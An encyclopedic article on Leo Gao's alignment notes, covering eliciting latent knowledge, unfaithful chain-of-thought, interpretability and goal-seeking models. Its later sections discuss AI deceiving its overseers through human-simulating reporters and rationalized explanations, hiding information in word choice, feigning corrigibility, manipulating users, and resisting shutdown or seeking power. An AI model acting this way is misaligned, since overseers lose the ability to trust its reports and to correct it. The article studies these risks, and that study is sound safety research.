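# Leo Gao's "Alignment Stream of Thought" notes

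## The notes and the problem they begin with

"Alignment Stream of Thought" is a sequence of ten short working notes by the AI researcher Leo Gao. Gao posted them in 2022 and 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers in AI safety, and on the Alignment Forum, its more technical sister site. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In the notes, Gao asks whether people can find out what a model knows, whether its concepts match human ones, how a trained model might come to pursue goals and hide them, and what an AI should optimize.

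Before writing the notes, Gao helped start EleutherAI, a research group that is now a non-profit institute. The group dates its founding to July 2020, when Gao, Connor Leahy and Sid Black opened a chat server for people who wanted to openly replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from that year. At the end of 2020 it released the Pile, a large collection of training text, and several models followed. One of them, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in early 2022 and was for a while the largest open-source language model.

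Gao later moved to OpenAI. In the November 2025 post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao described a method that Gao's team there had developed. The team trains a language model so that most of its internal connections are zero, which often makes the circuit behind a given behavior small enough to draw on a whiteboard. According to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026), Gao was still working on alignment at the company in March 2026 and had publicly criticized its contract with the Pentagon.

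Posts on LessWrong often begin with an "epistemic status", a line on how far the author trusts the contents. Gao's joking line for *Alignment Stream of Thought* is "statements dreamed up by the utterly Deranged". Gao then explains that many thoughts had gone unshared because they were not fully worked out, and that writing and posting often helped develop them. Anything in the sequence is therefore even more likely than Gao's usual posts to become outdated or lose Gao's endorsement. The notes also explain little background. Gao hoped eventually to distill the important insights into more legible posts, "once I'm less confused". In December 2026 the introduction still contained that sentence and had no link to a distillation.

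The list below follows the order of *Alignment Stream of Thought*. The three dates come from LessWrong's topic page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

1. "Observations about ELK" (26 March 2022), on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including facts that people cannot check.
2. "Some ways ELK could still be solvable in practice" (27 March 2022), on grounds for hope about the same problem.
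3. "Searching for consequentialist structure", on looking for whatever in a model steers toward outcomes.
4. "Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization", on deception by mesa-optimizers, trained models that run an explicit search of their own for options that score well on some objective.
5. "Some thoughts about LM monologue limitations and ELK", on what a language model's written reasoning can and cannot show about its knowledge.
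6. "Some thoughts about imperfect world modeling", on the trouble that a flawed model of the world causes.
7. "Consequentialist models as a superset of mesaoptimizers", on a wider category: models that steer the world toward some outcome despite disturbances, by whatever internal method.
8. "Humans Reflecting on HRH", on an idealized process in which people deliberate and each round also redesigns the next.
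9. "Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization", on agents that get reward by interfering with the process that produces it.
10. "Some thoughts on human abstractions" (16 March 2023), on whether models and people share concepts.

A post tagged "[ASoT]" is not necessarily by Gao, because at least two other people copied the format and the name. One introduced *Alignment stream of thought* as "Like Leo Gao's sequence", and the other credited Gao as the inspiration for their own *Alignment Stream of Thought*.

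### The diamond in the vault

ELK comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano heads. ARC set out the problem in a December 2021 report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using a story about a diamond in a vault. The owner can watch the vault through a camera. The vault has many actuators that could protect the diamond, but the owner does not know how to work them and so builds an AI system to do it.

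The core of that system is a predictor that takes in the stream of camera observations and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. The system searches over many action sequences and carries out the one with the best predicted consequences. Because the camera is its only source of information about those consequences, it chooses the actions whose results are predicted to look best on video.

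Some action sequences tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond whatever happens in the room. If the search finds one, it will rate that sequence as highly as one that really protects the diamond. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure that stands in for a goal to stop tracking that goal under hard optimization. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward outputs that people rate highly, has the same weakness wherever the raters cannot see what matters. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) notes that Christiano invented RLHF while leading alignment at OpenAI.

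If the predictor correctly forecasts the picture from a tampered camera, its internal state presumably contains information about the tampering that the owner lacks. This information is the latent knowledge, and ARC asks how to extract it.

The obvious approach is to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People supply the training answers, using cases simple enough for them to be sure. One reporter that does well in this training is the direct translator, which expresses the predictor's internal information about the world in human terms. Another is the human simulator, which extracts the forecast video from the predictor, predicts what a person watching it would believe, and outputs that as its answer.

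The direct translator and the human simulator both get a perfect score in training. For any case *x*, let *t*(*x*) be the true answer, which the predictor knows, and *h*(*x*) the answer a person would give after watching the video. The direct translator outputs *t*(*x*) and the human simulator outputs *h*(*x*). The training labels are the values of *h*, and since people label only cases they understand, *h*(*x*) = *t*(*x*) throughout the training set. If a few labels are mistaken, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces the mistakes. Their answers differ only when *h*(*x*) ≠ *t*(*x*), and those are the cases for which anyone would want a reporter. In an example from ARC's *ELK prize results*, the video shows a diamond. If the diamond is there, both answer "Yes". If it is gone, the human simulator still answers "Yes" and the direct translator answers "No".

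That comparison suggests rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's state, because the human simulator gives the same answer in two situations that the predictor can tell apart. But ARC found that a bad reporter can get around this too. It can use the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video, then answer as if that world were the real one. Suppose a person watching would be 95% sure that the diamond is safe. This reporter would say "No" about one time in twenty because of details in the predictor's state that have nothing to do with the diamond, so its answers would vary with the state but tell the owner nothing new.

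Throughout, ARC had one person propose a training strategy and another describe a bad reporter that would survive it. A plausible description was enough to reject the proposal. A strategy had to work in the worst case, so it could fail even if it would probably work on real models. Gao's second note is about this gap between the worst case and practice.

Christiano wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals* (January 2022) that ARC's counterexamples all rest on an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to represent the world. The report makes the mismatch precise by supposing that the predictor and the human reason with different Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables and the probabilistic links between them. The predictor's net might not contain anything that corresponds to "diamond".

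In the discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, the announcement of the work, a reply on ARC's behalf limited the problem to questions that the state of the world always settles. Whether a given state really contains a diamond, for example, is supposed to be unambiguous, even if no human could tell from the observations. Within that limit, the answers should stay right "no matter how alien the world gets".

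The human simulator is the best-known bad reporter, but there are others. In *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, the LessWrong user Towards_Keeperhood (2022) treats it as one example of a reporter that learns to reason for itself instead of looking at the predictor. Reasoning learned from human-level questions will not carry over to harder ones, whether or not it resembles human reasoning. On this account, ELK requires a reporter structured so that its answers come from the predictor's knowledge.

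EleutherAI, Gao's old group, later ran a project on the problem. Its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says there are no surefire ways to understand what trained systems believe, so when a system knows something its makers do not, they cannot be sure of recovering it. It adds that the most common approach is still some variation on asking the model what it thinks. Researchers were still working on the theory in 2026, when Friedl, Ward and colleagues published *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They treat the problem as part of honesty, which they define as accurately reporting one's beliefs about the world. The hard part is getting honest answers to questions about variables hidden from the person asking.

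### The first note and the charge of narrowness

Gao posted "Observations about ELK" seventeen days after ARC announced the results of its prize contest. The note is a series of observations that were shaping Gao's thinking about the problem at the time, not a finished argument. In an editor's note at the top, Gao described the post as an experiment with a lower bar for posting, said the conclusions were tentative and that some confusion remained, and thanked Peter Barnett and a user called AI_WAIFU for discussions.

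An exchange five weeks later makes it clearer why Gao thought ELK worth this attention. On 1 May 2022 a user called Miss Aligned AI attacked the whole project in *ELK shaving*. The title plays on "yak shaving", the endless run of small tasks that someone has to finish before starting the real one. The critic called ELK "an incredibly narrow slice in reasoning space". A hundred pages about causal diagrams and worst cases, the critic argued, let people feel that they are making progress and hold very nuanced discussions without addressing the central worry, that a sufficiently smart AI can do whatever it likes despite clever constraints. The critic also objected that one paragraph of the report seemed to amount to asking an AI whether it is telling the truth and concluding from a "no" that it is lying, and asked how trusting that answer differs from trusting the AI not to deceive anyone at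 all.

Gao disagreed, and thought ELK points at something "far more general than the exposition might lead one to believe". Gao replied that the causal diagrams make the idea concrete but are not a core part of it, and that the actual system is not very elaborate, since much of the report is about naive strategies and why they fail. Gao also described ELK as largely an attempt to overcome the limitations of two earlier proposals, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) and debate, and said it provides an upper bound on how powerful interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, can be in theory.

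Gao was right about the diagrams. Christiano had already written in January that the Bayes nets were "just one test case" and that ARC's training strategies did not depend on them. Earlier proposals such as IDA and debate try to extend human judgment. In IDA, people supervise a model with help from copies of a weaker one; in debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Gao did not say which limitations the reply referred to, but one suggested in the vault is that the model may know something that even a well-assisted judge would never find out.

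The claim about interpretability takes up one line and has no derivation. The reasoning is probably that a direct translator would report, in human terms, everything the predictor knows, and no tool for inspecting the predictor could reveal more. If so, any proof that some of this knowledge is out of reach for every possible reporter would also apply to interpretability tools. We can infer little from such a limit about how useful the tools are within it, since they can catch a tampered camera in many ordinary cases without working in the worst case.

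The critic's question about trust has a fairly good answer, although Gao's four points do not spell it out. A reporter whose answers merely sound right is a human simulator, or something like it, and ARC wrote its report because ordinary training cannot rule out such a reporter. The critic mistook this problem for a flaw in the solution. Gao's reply deals less well with the other complaint. In the vault story, the predictor only forecasts, and a separate search chooses the actions. Gao does not explain in any of the four points what happens to ELK if the model being questioned has its own goals and some reason to hide them.

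## Whether a model's knowledge can be put into human concepts

In the second note, Gao supposes that ELK is impossible by ARC's worst-case standard and asks how people might still solve it in practice. Gao could think of two main ways. A model's concepts may be close enough to ours that the direct translator stays simple. Or people may be able to scale up science until they can find out for themselves what the predictor knows.

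### Shared concepts or cheap science

The researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers hope that a model's knowledge can be put into human concepts. The Topos Institute's slides *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* explain his idea that an abstraction summarizes the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away. A box of gas holds an enormous number of moving molecules, but someone outside it mostly needs only the few quantities in the gas law *PV* = *nRT*. According to the hypothesis, most human concepts work this way, and many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same ones.

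If that is right, a model that already has something like our concept of a diamond needs only a small reporter to express it. Language models seem most likely to share our concepts, because language carries human abstractions. In an undated research proposal, Gao proposed testing whether they do and how this changes with model size, including experiments in toy environments on whether training favors human simulators. If models do share our concepts at the relevant scales, researchers could avoid the hard case of ELK. Otherwise, the results would warn them against a whole class of approaches.

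In the second note, Gao reports having once been a lot more optimistic. Gao argues that human-like concepts cannot be optimal in the limit, since a predictor with unlimited resources would do better to simulate all the air molecules. So even if natural abstractions hold for some models, they must eventually stop being the best choice, and after that the concepts get weirder and weirder. For the hope to come true, models must use human-like concepts over some range of ability, and that range must include the dangerous models. Gao calls this "plausible but kind of iffy". Gao thinks the question is worth testing by experiment but warns against reading too much into good results, because a trend toward more human-like concepts in larger models could reverse before the models become powerful enough to matter.

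The argument from the limit is sound, but it doesn't show how capable models would have to be before they stopped using human concepts. No real predictor can simulate the air molecule by molecule, so limited computing power will always be a reason to use summaries. If Wentworth is right that little besides the summary affects things far away, even a much stronger predictor would gain little from the extra detail on most questions that people ask. Gao's point is a good reason not to extrapolate from today's models, but it doesn't show that the hope of putting a model's knowledge into human concepts will fail.

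If there is no hard ceiling on how good people can get at science, and getting better does not take many more resources, the vault's owner could also keep investigating until they discover the tampering. Gao points out that this would remove most of the reason for ELK. The reporter would then be like a reward model, which saves labor by predicting ratings that people could have given themselves. That might be hugely important in practice, but the reporter could not do anything fundamentally new. Gao was not very hopeful about existing methods for scaling science, but said that this opinion was based on little thought and could easily change.

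### The papier-mâché tree

Gao returned to shared concepts a year later in *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, with a warning that it was "written fast instead of not at all". Gao argues against the idea that a model that understands people must also have the concepts they want it to use.

Suppose a predictor's camera shows a person looking at objects and deciding whether they are trees. The person follows some procedure to reach each verdict, and learning that procedure helps the predictor forecast the verdicts. But the procedure can give the wrong answer, for example if someone replaces a tree with a papier-mâché copy that the person cannot tell from the original. In the notation used for the vault, the human answer *h* is then "yes" and the true answer *t* is "no". The person will call the copy a tree, so the predictor must compute *h* rather than *t* to forecast the verdict correctly.

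People mean more by "tree" than whatever passes their own test. Gao tries to define this further meaning as the verdict they would reach after a learning process they endorse, such as studying a biology textbook. That process may never settle, may settle on something other than what is actually a tree, or may take extremely long, so the concept may not be well defined. Even if it is, it is less useful than their own test, which can be fooled, for predicting what people will do. Training on human text doesn't reward a model for developing this concept, and Gao says the same of images and video.

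Finding the concept "tree" inside a model is therefore not enough. Gao had once hoped that language models would learn human values from human data, and that people could then direct a model's search for good actions toward those values, a plan alignment researchers call "retargeting the search". But the best predictor of people's judgments is the procedure they actually follow, including its mistakes, so a system that optimized for trees in this sense could fill the garden with papier-mâché trees. RLHF fails in the same way. Asking in plain English for what is *actually* a tree doesn't help either, because the model still has to interpret the word "actually".

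To predict what the camera will show, the predictor still needs information about what the object is made of, because a paper copy of a tree goes soft in the rain and a real tree does not. That information must be somewhere in the predictor's best guess about the world, but it may not be in a form that matches the human concept of a tree. In Gao's optimistic case, "actually a tree" happens to be useful in the model's own ontology, or easy to map from it. Gao wrote that "a sizeable chunk of my remaining optimism lies here", but expected the ontology to move further from ours as models became more capable.

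In the comments, one reader asked whether the foolable concept might be good enough if people only want an honest and correctable AI to help them build its successor. In that case, if nobody optimizes very hard, the difference between looking like a tree and being one may seldom matter. Gao found this plausible, but the note was about really superhuman systems and disputed the claim that having human concepts somewhere inside one is enough for things to go well. The same reader asked whether a human society would also drift away from its ideals. Gao replied that we would endorse some kinds of drift and not others, and that the note was really about a different failure, in which a system fills the universe with pictures of smiling humans.

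Another reader doubted that the argument would hold for a model that acts in a real environment and gets rewards from a person. The reader thought such a model would have to learn which things in the world words refer to in order to please someone who asks it to cut down a tree. Gao answered with the example of a papier-mâché tree. The person giving the rewards still uses the same test, so a substitute that passes it earns the same reward. Real environments help to the extent that the person can walk up and tap the trunk. This makes the test harder to fool, so that only a more capable system could make a fake that still passes.

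### Twenty answers that nobody has

Gao still takes seriously the intuition that "the actual thing" should be simple to point to, and credits the researcher Collin Burns with an excellent argument for it. The argument starts with a list of questions that humans can't answer, together with the correct answers. If the predictor knows those answers, the direct translator gets them all right, while a human simulator would do so only by luck. The list therefore singles out the direct translator.

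If each question rules out half of the remaining candidate reporters, *k* answers reduce *N* candidates to *N*/2ᵏ, so 20 independent yes/no answers are enough to pick one reporter out of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. This limits how complex the direct translator can be even if nobody knows the answers, because the correct string of answers is still only 20 bits long.

Burns (2022), in a companion post to the paper *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, guessed that even fewer bits would be enough. Burns expected a future language model to represent only a handful of "truth-like" features, such as what a human would say and what the model itself believes. Choosing among them might take one to three bits, and Burns thought that needing ten, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different. People might be able to tell the human and model features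 apart without knowing the correct answers, because on a question that only a superhuman model can judge, the feature for human opinion should be near 50/50 and the feature for the model's own belief should be confident.

Burns's method for finding such features, contrast-consistent search, uses no human labels. It searches a model's internal activations for a feature that gives opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation. According to a later review under the post, it beat asking the model directly by about 4% on average but has not proved a particularly promising way to get at knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features meet the same condition. A feature can do so by assigning any yes/no property of a question to the statement and the opposite to the negation. This undermines the hope that a search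 would find only a few candidates. It weakens the counting argument less, because the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

Gao replies that the direct translator may have low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it, but "only in a trivial sense". That measure puts no limit on how long the program runs. The solution to a very hard but solvable problem is only as complex as the problem's statement, since a short program can contain the statement and search until it finds the solution. Such a program could use the twenty answers to check whether it had found the direct translator, but the search could still take an enormous amount of computation, and the translator could require a huge neural network. Ordinary training might never find it. Gao pictures a person in a room with a computer that simulates the scene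 molecule by molecule. Even if the person understands that you want to know what is actually going on, they would still have to work it out from the molecules.

Gao's example of a question beyond human reach was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers. The question therefore no longer belongs on Burns's list, because anyone who follows the news can answer it, and so can a human simulator. Burns's argument still holds, since any question that people cannot yet answer can replace this one.

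The proof also illustrates Gao's reply. The hypothesis can be stated in one sentence and the answer is a single bit, yet the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers exceeded 250,000 pages, according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026).

### Explanations in the model's own words

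It would be simpler to have a language model write out its thinking before it answers, and to read that. Gao's fifth note is about how this can go wrong. People are very good at settling on a conclusion and then composing respectable reasons for it, and a model that imitates them learns to do the same. Putting the explanation first does not prevent this. Let *q* be the question, *e* an explanation and *b* a conclusion the model may already lean toward. The probability of writing *e* is then

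*p*(*e* | *q*) = Σ *p*(*b* | *q*) *p*(*e* | *q*, *b*), summed over all conclusions *b*.

The explanation comes before the answer and in some sense determines it. But the model may have generated that explanation because it supports a likely conclusion, whether or not the reasoning is valid.

A model's answer can also depend on its explanation without depending on what the words mean. The model could store information in its choice of words, or use the extra length to do more computation in its internal state. Some models also rely less on written reasoning than earlier models did. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra can do a greatly expanded set of tasks without written reasoning.

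Gao also worries about people reading the monologue to check whether a model is deceptive. If they reject models or actions because of what it reveals, they punish an evil action more when its explanation is honest than when it is innocent-sounding, which discourages honest explanations.

Something inside the model has to turn its actual thinking into text, and this part plays the role of the reporter in ELK. If the model's concepts are alien enough, translating the thinking may take more work than simulating how a person would justify the answer, in which case the monologue comes from a human simulator.

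After a discussion with someone called Kyle, Gao added a correction saying that a model that generalizes human concepts correctly need not have a compact direct translator. The model might tell real trees from papier-mâché ones in every new garden, but have an internal state so tangled that reading "tree" off it takes an enormous circuit. This weakens the second note's hope about shared concepts, because Gao had inferred there that a model with a similar ontology would have a simple translator. It also means that good behavior on new cases does not prove that anyone can read the model's internal state.

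### Testing explanations against behavior

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanations help an observer predict what it will do. A model reads a short description, for example of a patient, answers a yes/no question such as whether the patient has heart disease, and explains the answer. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a similar patient who differs in one or two features. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

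(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, for instance, the score would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 11% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some access to their own reasons. The researchers drew the same conclusion when they used written reasoning traces instead of explanations for the user. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve and kill the men when the sexes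 were swapped.

That is the kind of rationalization Gao described. The overall scores are better than a reader of the note might expect, although Gao had allowed that we might be lucky with models of the relevant size. The test cannot settle the ELK part of the worry, because people already have words for every feature in these cases, such as age or chest pain.

Another kind of test plants a hint in a multiple-choice question and checks whether a model that switches to the hinted answer admits why. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026), a project run on Redwood Research's automated research system, tried this on 30 models. All of them acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 points. Removing questions that the models sometimes got right without help shrank the gap to 19 points. The scores also depend on which model judges the transcripts.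 Claude 3 Opus rated the same transcripts as much less honest than Claude Opus 4.8 did. Silence about a hint is weak evidence by itself, since *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) reports that models given more room to reason mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings.

### Circuits small enough to read

In his later research at OpenAI, Gao looked for a model's concepts in its internals. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations with only a few of their own units active at a time. Ideally, each unit stands for one concept. Because language models learn so many concepts, the autoencoder has to be very large, and the team trained one with 16 million units on activations from GPT-4. Gao's team later wrote in *Weight-sparse transformers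 have interpretable circuits* that circuits built from such units may partly reflect the researchers' choice of abstraction rather than the model's own mechanism.

The 2025 work avoids this by making the model simpler. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The team trained small models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers which kind it is, and a later layer copies that information to the end of the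 string.

The best evidence that the team had understood a circuit was a correct prediction about when it would fail. The model determines how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so the team predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. It did, and very long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so the team does not expect the method to fully explain the strongest models. The paper also says that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". That would confirm Gao's earlier worry about alien concepts, but we cannot tell from circuits for closing strings whether the worry is justified.

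In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao counts this work as progress toward "increasingly simple and rigorously-faithful circuits". A replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, casts doubt on whether the circuits are faithful. The replication mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. But the same search found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The circuit got more than 95% of these right, although nothing in the model's training had required this skill.

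In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search used only sentences in which the two names differed in gender, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the opposite of the second name's gender. Many circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model still got 81% of the same-gender sentences right, so it must have been doing something else. A circuit, like a monologue, can therefore give the right answer for reasons that were not the model's. According to the replication, the problem came from the search, not from sparse training. A commenter proposed a stricter search that deletes random or deliberately awkward subsets of the other nodes, so that a circuit cannot pass because of one lucky combination of deletions.

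## Goal-seeking models, deception and the vetting of plans

The models in Gao's third, fourth, sixth and seventh notes pursue outcomes, unlike the predictor in the vault. Such a model may have an incentive to hide information, and people have to judge its plans as well as its answers.

### The $1 apple

Gao's third note starts from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky argues that anything that arrives at the truth must be doing something like Bayesian reasoning somewhere, however inefficiently. Bayesian reasoning uses a mathematical rule to revise beliefs in the light of evidence. Gao finds it plausible that consequentialism has the same role in achieving goals. He uses the word to mean the ability to reach a goal from a wide range of starting states, rather than in its ethical sense of judging acts by their results. A system can have this ability to varying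 degrees and need not be perfectly rational.

Every goal then requires some minimum of consequentialism. Gao compares this to buying an apple for $1, where any plan that collects less than $1 fails. An agent that collects $100 is more dangerous than one that collects $1, but if even $1 is too dangerous, crippling the $100 agent until it collects only $1 does little good. The goal Gao has in mind is a "pivotal action", which in this debate means a single act that decisively improves humanity's chances with AI. Gao reads Yudkowsky as arguing that such an act is so difficult that even the minimum consequentialism it requires is too dangerous. Gao's main conclusion is that people must work out how to align consequentialists, because making them worse at reaching goals doesn't solve the problem.

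Whether that follows depends on *L*, the least consequentialism that a job requires, and *U*, the most that is safe without a solution to alignment. If *L* ≤ *U*, people can weaken the AI until it is safe and still get the job done. The apple argument applies only if *L* > *U*. Gao thinks comparing the two would be productive but estimates neither.

One way to lower *L* is to give the AI a smaller task. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building an AI just good enough to make more progress on alignment than people can. He argued that it would not need to set its own goals, pursue them over long periods or keep a persistent memory.

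Gao also gives an intuition for why consequentialists would resist shutdown. Let *A* be the set of plans that very probably reach the goal even if people try to stop them. Let *B* be the slightly larger set that very probably reach it as long as nobody tries to stop them. The plans we want are in *B* but not in *A*, since they work if left alone and halt when told to. Gao expects these to be a very small share of *B* if simpler plans are given more weight. A good plan has to withstand many kinds of disturbance, and making it yield only to people trying to stop it requires an extra, rather unnatural condition.

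By default, most plans that work would also involve seeking power and resisting correction. Some would only appear to allow correction, which makes the good plans even harder to identify. Gao adds that crippling an AI too much might backfire, because its most promising plans could then begin with building an uncrippled AI.

### Goals with something else mixed in

Gao's count assumes that the system picks plans for their success alone. Steven Byrnes had already questioned this in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. An AI is corrigible if it lets people shut it down or change its goals. Byrnes sketches a corrigible AI that scores each plan on how well it fits "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and how well it fits "the humans will remain in control", then combines the two scores, for example as a weighted average. With equal weights, a plan that scores 10 for paperclips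 and 0 for control averages 5, and loses to a plan that scores 7 and 9, which averages 8.

The second score can't be a ranking of final outcomes, because an AI that cared only about people *ending up* in control could take over now and hand power back much later. Byrnes's AI would also have a reason to stay corrigible, since a plan in which the AI rewrote itself or built an uncontrollable successor would score badly on control.

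Byrnes concedes that an AI with only the first goal would make more paperclips, and that nobody knows what happens when a concept like "in control" breaks down in strange situations. One commenter found the proposal far too abstract and asked Byrnes to write "the humans remain in control" as a mathematical function in a toy environment. Another pointed out that earlier research on corrigibility had already used preferences over whole histories.

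I think Byrnes's reply defeats the count, because halting on request is no longer an odd exception to the AI's aims. But the difficulty then lies in the concept of control. If the AI learns that concept from what people call being in control, it may learn a situation in which people merely believe they are in charge, the equivalent of a papier-mâché tree. A weighted average also lets a large enough gain in paperclips make up for any loss of control, unless someone caps the paperclip score.

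An AI might also pursue goals only in some contexts. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue, the two participants discuss whether an AI that can complete a six-month machine learning project would also think of breaking into a server to get more computing power. One says not necessarily, because a system could look ahead when it plays chess but only repeat jokes it has heard. It could likewise know how to take over a server without ever using that knowledge to plan.

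The other participant answers that research consists largely of noticing what you lack and getting it, so an AI that has learned to do this in thousands of settings would probably do it in this one too. They add that any really new six-month project would contain more than ten steps further from the training data than the server break-in. The first participant has no refutation, but neither has a way to measure how far a step is from the training data, so the argument rests on intuition. It is also weaker for routine work, which seldom calls for anything new.

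### When nobody can see anything wrong

Gao does not think it is safe enough to use AI only as a tool that answers questions or suggests plans, with people making the decisions. Gao's reason is that the person and the tool together are still a system trying to reach a goal, so the minimum applies to the pair. The person gains a little control by choosing which steps of reasoning to use, but Gao considers this only about as safe as having people check an agent's plans. A deceptive tool could manipulate its user through carefully chosen answers.

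Even an honest tool causes trouble if most plans that look fine are bad. To find a plan that works and that people will approve, the system has to select partly for approval itself, so by Goodhart's law approval stops being a good sign of safety. Gao does not know how common bad but convincing plans are, and it may take a lot of effort to make a harmful plan sound useful. But "I can't see anything going wrong with this" is a much weaker standard than "nothing will go wrong with this", and Gao thinks it highly likely that many dangerous plans meet only the weaker one.

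Gao therefore calls it a core difficulty that people must pick good plans with extremely high precision. Precision is the share of approved plans that are safe, so people may reject some safe plans but must approve almost no dangerous ones. In an invented example, 100 safe plans and 900 unsafe ones pass review, for a precision of 10%. If a second review rejects half of the safe plans and 99% of the unsafe ones, 50 safe and 9 unsafe plans remain, and precision rises to about 85%. Although that would be excellent for screening job applicants, it is far too low for plans that could each end in catastrophe.

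Leike is more hopeful because evaluation is usually easier than generation. Comparing smartphones is much easier than building a better one. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. AI can also help people evaluate work. In one experiment Leike cites, people with a model's critiques found 50% more flaws than people without.

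Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so the 77% is less impressive than it looks. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees are right, since both can miss the same flaw. Leike's own caveats are closer to Gao's worry. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden flaw in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this trick will miss it. If code might be malicious and nobody dares to run it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

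How many approved plans are bad also depends on where they come from. In a LessWrong debate, one participant supposed that 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals for aligning AI would look promising to a reviewer and that only 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct. A promising proposal picked at random would then have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct, and selecting more strongly for proposals that look promising would not help. Another participant objected that the same count applies to proposals by humans and leaves out how good the reviewer is. Human authors make honest mistakes, but few of them write proposals designed to look right and be wrong, so the count is worrying only when the proposals come from a system that optimizes for approval.

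*Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that people have a decent record of evaluating work in fields such as biology, physics and computer science, and a worse one in philosophy and futurism. Reviewers of scientific work can often run another experiment, but a pivotal action has to go right the first time. So Leike's argument is a good reason to expect useful supervised research, but not to expect the near-perfect precision that Gao asks for.

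### Steering without search

Until the seventh note, Gao had mostly written about mesa-optimizers as *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) defines them: systems that run an internal search and explicitly represent an objective. Gao was unsure whether a language model imitating a goal-seeking person would count, and so separated the effect, steering toward a goal, from the mechanism that produces it. Mesa-optimizers became one kind of consequentialist model, the kind that steers by explicit search.

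AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players, combined a network that suggests moves with a search through possible continuations. Without the search, the network still steers games toward wins, however hard Gao tries to stop it. At the extreme, a lookup table with the best answer to every situation would do the same without any thinking. A thermostat follows a simple rule, and its designers did the optimizing, but it still keeps a room at 20 degrees when someone opens a window.

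Gao argues that the danger comes from a model's ability to steer toward a goal. If training gives a model that is good at steering a slightly wrong goal, it will competently pursue that goal, whereas another model would fail. Self-preservation and deception help with many goals, whether the model searches for plans or acts out of habit.

The wider category includes even a thermostat, so belonging to it can't be what makes a model dangerous. Gao agrees that consequentialism is a matter of degree. The lookup table is possible only in principle. Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, so there are up to 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 10¹⁷². Any real player has to compress that table enormously, and comparing options is one of the best ways to do it.

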